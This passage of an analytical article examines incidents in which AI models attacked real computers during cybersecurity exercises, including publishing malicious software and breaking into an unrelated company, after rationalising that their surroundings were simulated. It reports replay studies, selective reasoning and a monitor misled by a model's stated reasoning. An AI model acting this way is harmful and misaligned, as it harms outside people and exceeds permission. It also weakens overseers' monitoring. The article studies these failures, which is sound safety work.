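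In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Early in the run, it noted in its reasoning that the library's protections smelled "like the REAL internet" and that, if so, its plan would be a real attack and not acceptable. It later decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the computers' date of 2026 for a sign of staging. A model's training text ends before anyone uses the model, so the true date will often look like the future to it. When security companies' scanners installed the software, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

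An internal research model of roughly equal ability investigated more carefully. After its intended target shut down, it ran experiments to test whether the internet it could reach was real. It found a security certificate that exactly matched the genuine one, but also a reply that seemed to arrive too fast and a well-known public file store that seemed to be missing. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped.

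In a fuller study that September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined whether the models could have judged their surroundings more accurately. Researchers showed separate copies of each model the same observations one at a time, without the preceding context, and compared the copies' judgments with the model's reasoning during the run.

| | Copies: signs of a real system | During the run: real | During the run: simulated | During the run: unclear or no view |
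|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 79% | 1% | 72% | 27% |
| Internal research model | 66% | 31% | 38% | 31% |

The figures for the internal model cover only the period when it was weighing the question, so the two rows are not strictly comparable.

These gaps do not prove bias by themselves. Mythos 5 had been told that there was no internet access and the copies had not, which gave it reason to interpret the same observations differently. But signs that the instruction was wrong kept appearing during its run of nearly 1,900 actions, and its reasoning clearly treated an observation as a sign of the real internet only three times.

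The other two models made a different mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed that the company was taking part because its name nearly matched the invented one's. When researchers stopped the replayed run to ask, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. When they then asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that its actions went beyond what anyone had allowed. In the fourth case, an early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but nearly always took the outside computers for part of the exercise. It had tried eight times to give up the task, but a fault in the setup had prevented it.

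### Did the models believe that they were in a simulation?

In July, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it withdrew this interpretation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts of their beliefs.

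If a false belief explains an action, correcting the belief should change the action. The researchers tested this by replaying Mythos 5's run from particular points with altered evidence. At the point where the model committed to its plan, they strengthened the signs of a real internet. The model then acknowledged in its reasoning that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, the same share as before. At an earlier point, before it had done anything harmful, it left the intended network in between 74 and 89 per cent of replays, whichever way the evidence pointed.

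Only an unambiguous statement made a clear difference. When the researchers added a line saying that the computer was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never went ahead by the original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90 per cent of the time when it was the last thing the model read, but only 40 per cent of the time when three steps of the model's own work followed it. The model may therefore have gone ahead partly because it tended to continue whatever it was already doing.

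Its answers also varied with factors unrelated to whether the internet was real. It was twice as likely to admit possible harm (27 per cent against 13) if the question came as a private note that its operators would not read. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. By the time it published the software, almost none did, although the evidence for this had grown.

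In one replay, a researcher asked Mythos 5 for the probability that the target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. The researcher then asked why it was going ahead if there was a 5 per cent chance of doing real harm. It replied that the figure had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true one was 1 to 2 per cent or less. The researcher had given it no new evidence, only pointed out what 5 per cent implied. In 56 per cent of such exchanges the model fell back on saying that its surroundings were certainly simulated, and in 7 per cent it stopped or limited what it was doing.

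Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness in pursuing a task. This explanation fits the replays better than the first reading does. It doesn't follow that Mythos 5 secretly knew the truth, and the researchers found no sign that it was aware of misleading anyone. People also avoid looking closely at questions when one of the answers would be unwelcome, and they can do this without knowing the answer.

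The evidence has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. A model's written reasoning leaves out some of what influences it, and its answers depend on how a question is worded. The replays begin partway through a run, so the model may be continuing behaviour already in the transcript. Another AI model makes up the results of its actions. Tools that translate a network's internal activity into words picked up a signal that the environment was real in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning called it simulated, but these tools sometimes produce false details. AI graders sorted most of the results, and people could not check them all. Whether language models have beliefs is also an open question, and Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what having them would mean.

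METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate the incidents with access to the records and to Anthropic's staff. It does not seem to have published its findings as of early December 2026.

The UK government's AI Security Institute studied a separate case from its own tests, in which Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the exercise. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding more and more evidence that its target was a real person outside the exercise. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered,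 when asked, that continuing would do harm and was out of bounds. After sixteen, it still continued in every replay. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 replays.

Six of the seven models tested, including two from OpenAI, frequently continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would harm real people. The institute shared its findings with Anthropic but ran its own experiments, so one company's methods are unlikely to explain the gap between the models' answers and their actions.

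### A simulation that explains everything

Some of the reasons Mythos 5 gave were not evidence. In the British case, the target's files included instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model inferred that their maintainer was an AI playing a part. As Järviniemi and colleagues point out, a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it doesn't favour either hypothesis. The researchers counted 15 kinds of clearly invalid reason in the models' answers, and all of them supported the conclusion that the person was simulated.

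When Mythos 5 came across websites that no ordinary exercise would include, it wrote that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". This explanation resembles the sceptic's vat hypothesis, which can account for every experience a person could have. A reasoner who answers each sign of reality by supposing a better simulation can never discover that its surroundings are real.

A model that rules out a simple simulation should not become equally confident that it is in a more elaborate one. Suppose a model starts out 98 per cent confident that it is in a simple sealed exercise, as its instructions say. It thinks there is a 1.9 per cent chance that a mistake has left it on the real internet, and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is in a sealed replica of the whole internet. Then it finds thousands of working websites. This rules out the simple exercise but is equally likely under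 the other two hypotheses, so their odds stay at 19 to 1. The model should now be 95 per cent confident that the internet is real. If it is still 98 per cent confident that it is in a simulation, it has wrongly given the replica the probability it had assigned to the simple exercise.

The model's high initial confidence that it was in a simulation was reasonable, since its instructions said so and such exercises often contain realistic details. Its mistake was staying so confident when the details went beyond what such an exercise would contain. Unlike a lifelong brain in a vat, it also had good reason to think a replica of the internet unlikely, because hardly anyone would copy all of it for a test.

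Anthropic suspects that training contributes to the mistake. Many training settings are simulations, so a model that decides "simulation" whenever it is unsure will usually be right during training. The researchers could not find a single cause, but biased reasoning became less severe when they gave a version of Mythos 5 more practice at tasks where the right response is to accept failure and stop. That version's median score was 2 on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4 for the released version.

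Bad reasoning can also mislead whoever relies on it. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads records of a model's actions and flags dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the accompanying reasoning, and about 50 per cent when it could see only the actions and their results. Mythos 5 had claimed in its reasoning that everything was simulated, and the monitor apparently accepted this without other evidence.

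### Acting when the setting may be real

A model that is unsure whether its surroundings are real still has to decide what to do. Suppose that going ahead gains G if the setting is simulated and does harm H if it is real, and that stopping gains and costs nothing. If the probability that the setting is real is p, going ahead is better than stopping only when

(1 − p) × G > p × H,

which means that H must be less than (1 − p)/p times G. At 5 per cent, the limit is 0.95/0.05, or 19.

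| Probability that the setting is real | Go ahead only if the harm is less than |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 times the gain |
| 20% | 4 times the gain |
| 5% | 19 times the gain |
| 1% | 99 times the gain |
| 0.1% | 999 times the gain |

For Mythos 5, the gain was success in one test, and the harm was malicious software on strangers' computers and a break-in at a company unconnected to the test. This harm is surely more than 19 times the gain, and probably more than 99 times. So the model should have stopped even if its lower estimate had been right, and a sincere belief that it was probably in a simulation would not have justified continuing. Unlike a person who wrongly assumes that there is an external world, a model that wrongly assumes it is in a simulation can harm other people.

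A developer may run the same model thousands of times. If a thousand runs look the same and 5 per cent of them are real, a model that always goes ahead with a harmful action will do real harm about fifty times.

Besides going ahead or stopping, an AI system can often ask whether its setting is real. Suppose going ahead gains 1 if the setting is simulated and does 100 of harm if it is real, and the probability that it is real is 5 per cent. Going ahead is then worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 on average, and stopping is worth 0. If asking the organisers, who always know the answer, lowers the value by 0.1, then asking and going ahead only if they confirm that the setting is simulated is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. In these runs, no person was there to answer. But when Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a permitted way to end a task that had become impossible, the model used it every time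 within four steps of finding that its target was gone.

The calculation is only as good as the probability, which comes from the reasoner whose judgement is in question. If a quarter of the settings that a model gives a 5 per cent chance of being real turn out to be real, the limit should be 3, not 19. A model that has evidence that it is prone to this error could instead follow a fixed rule and treat any setting as real when a mistake there would be serious, unless someone in a position to know says otherwise. It would then sometimes refuse a harmless exercise, but the organisers could usually fix that with a sentence saying that the setting is not real.

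The rule would also make tests easier to interpret. Anthropic built simulated exercises similar to the real incidents, and Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs. Two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent, and only when they had stated that the setting was a simulation. They were right, so nobody was harmed, and it is hard to say what they would have done in a real setting. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a fault. That seems sensible, because a model that behaves well only when it thinks the consequences are real can do harm when it mistakes a real setting for a simulation.

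Opus 4.7's case shows that correctly judging whether the surroundings are real is not enough either. In replays of its run, the model engaged with the target about two thirds of the time, even when given evidence that it was a long-established business. A notice saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23 per cent, mostly reading, such as visits to public pages. A stronger note from the operator reduced it to zero. A computer that the organisers never meant to include is off limits whether or not it is real, so a model can check whether it has permission without settling that question first. None of the four prompts had specified which systems the exercise covered.
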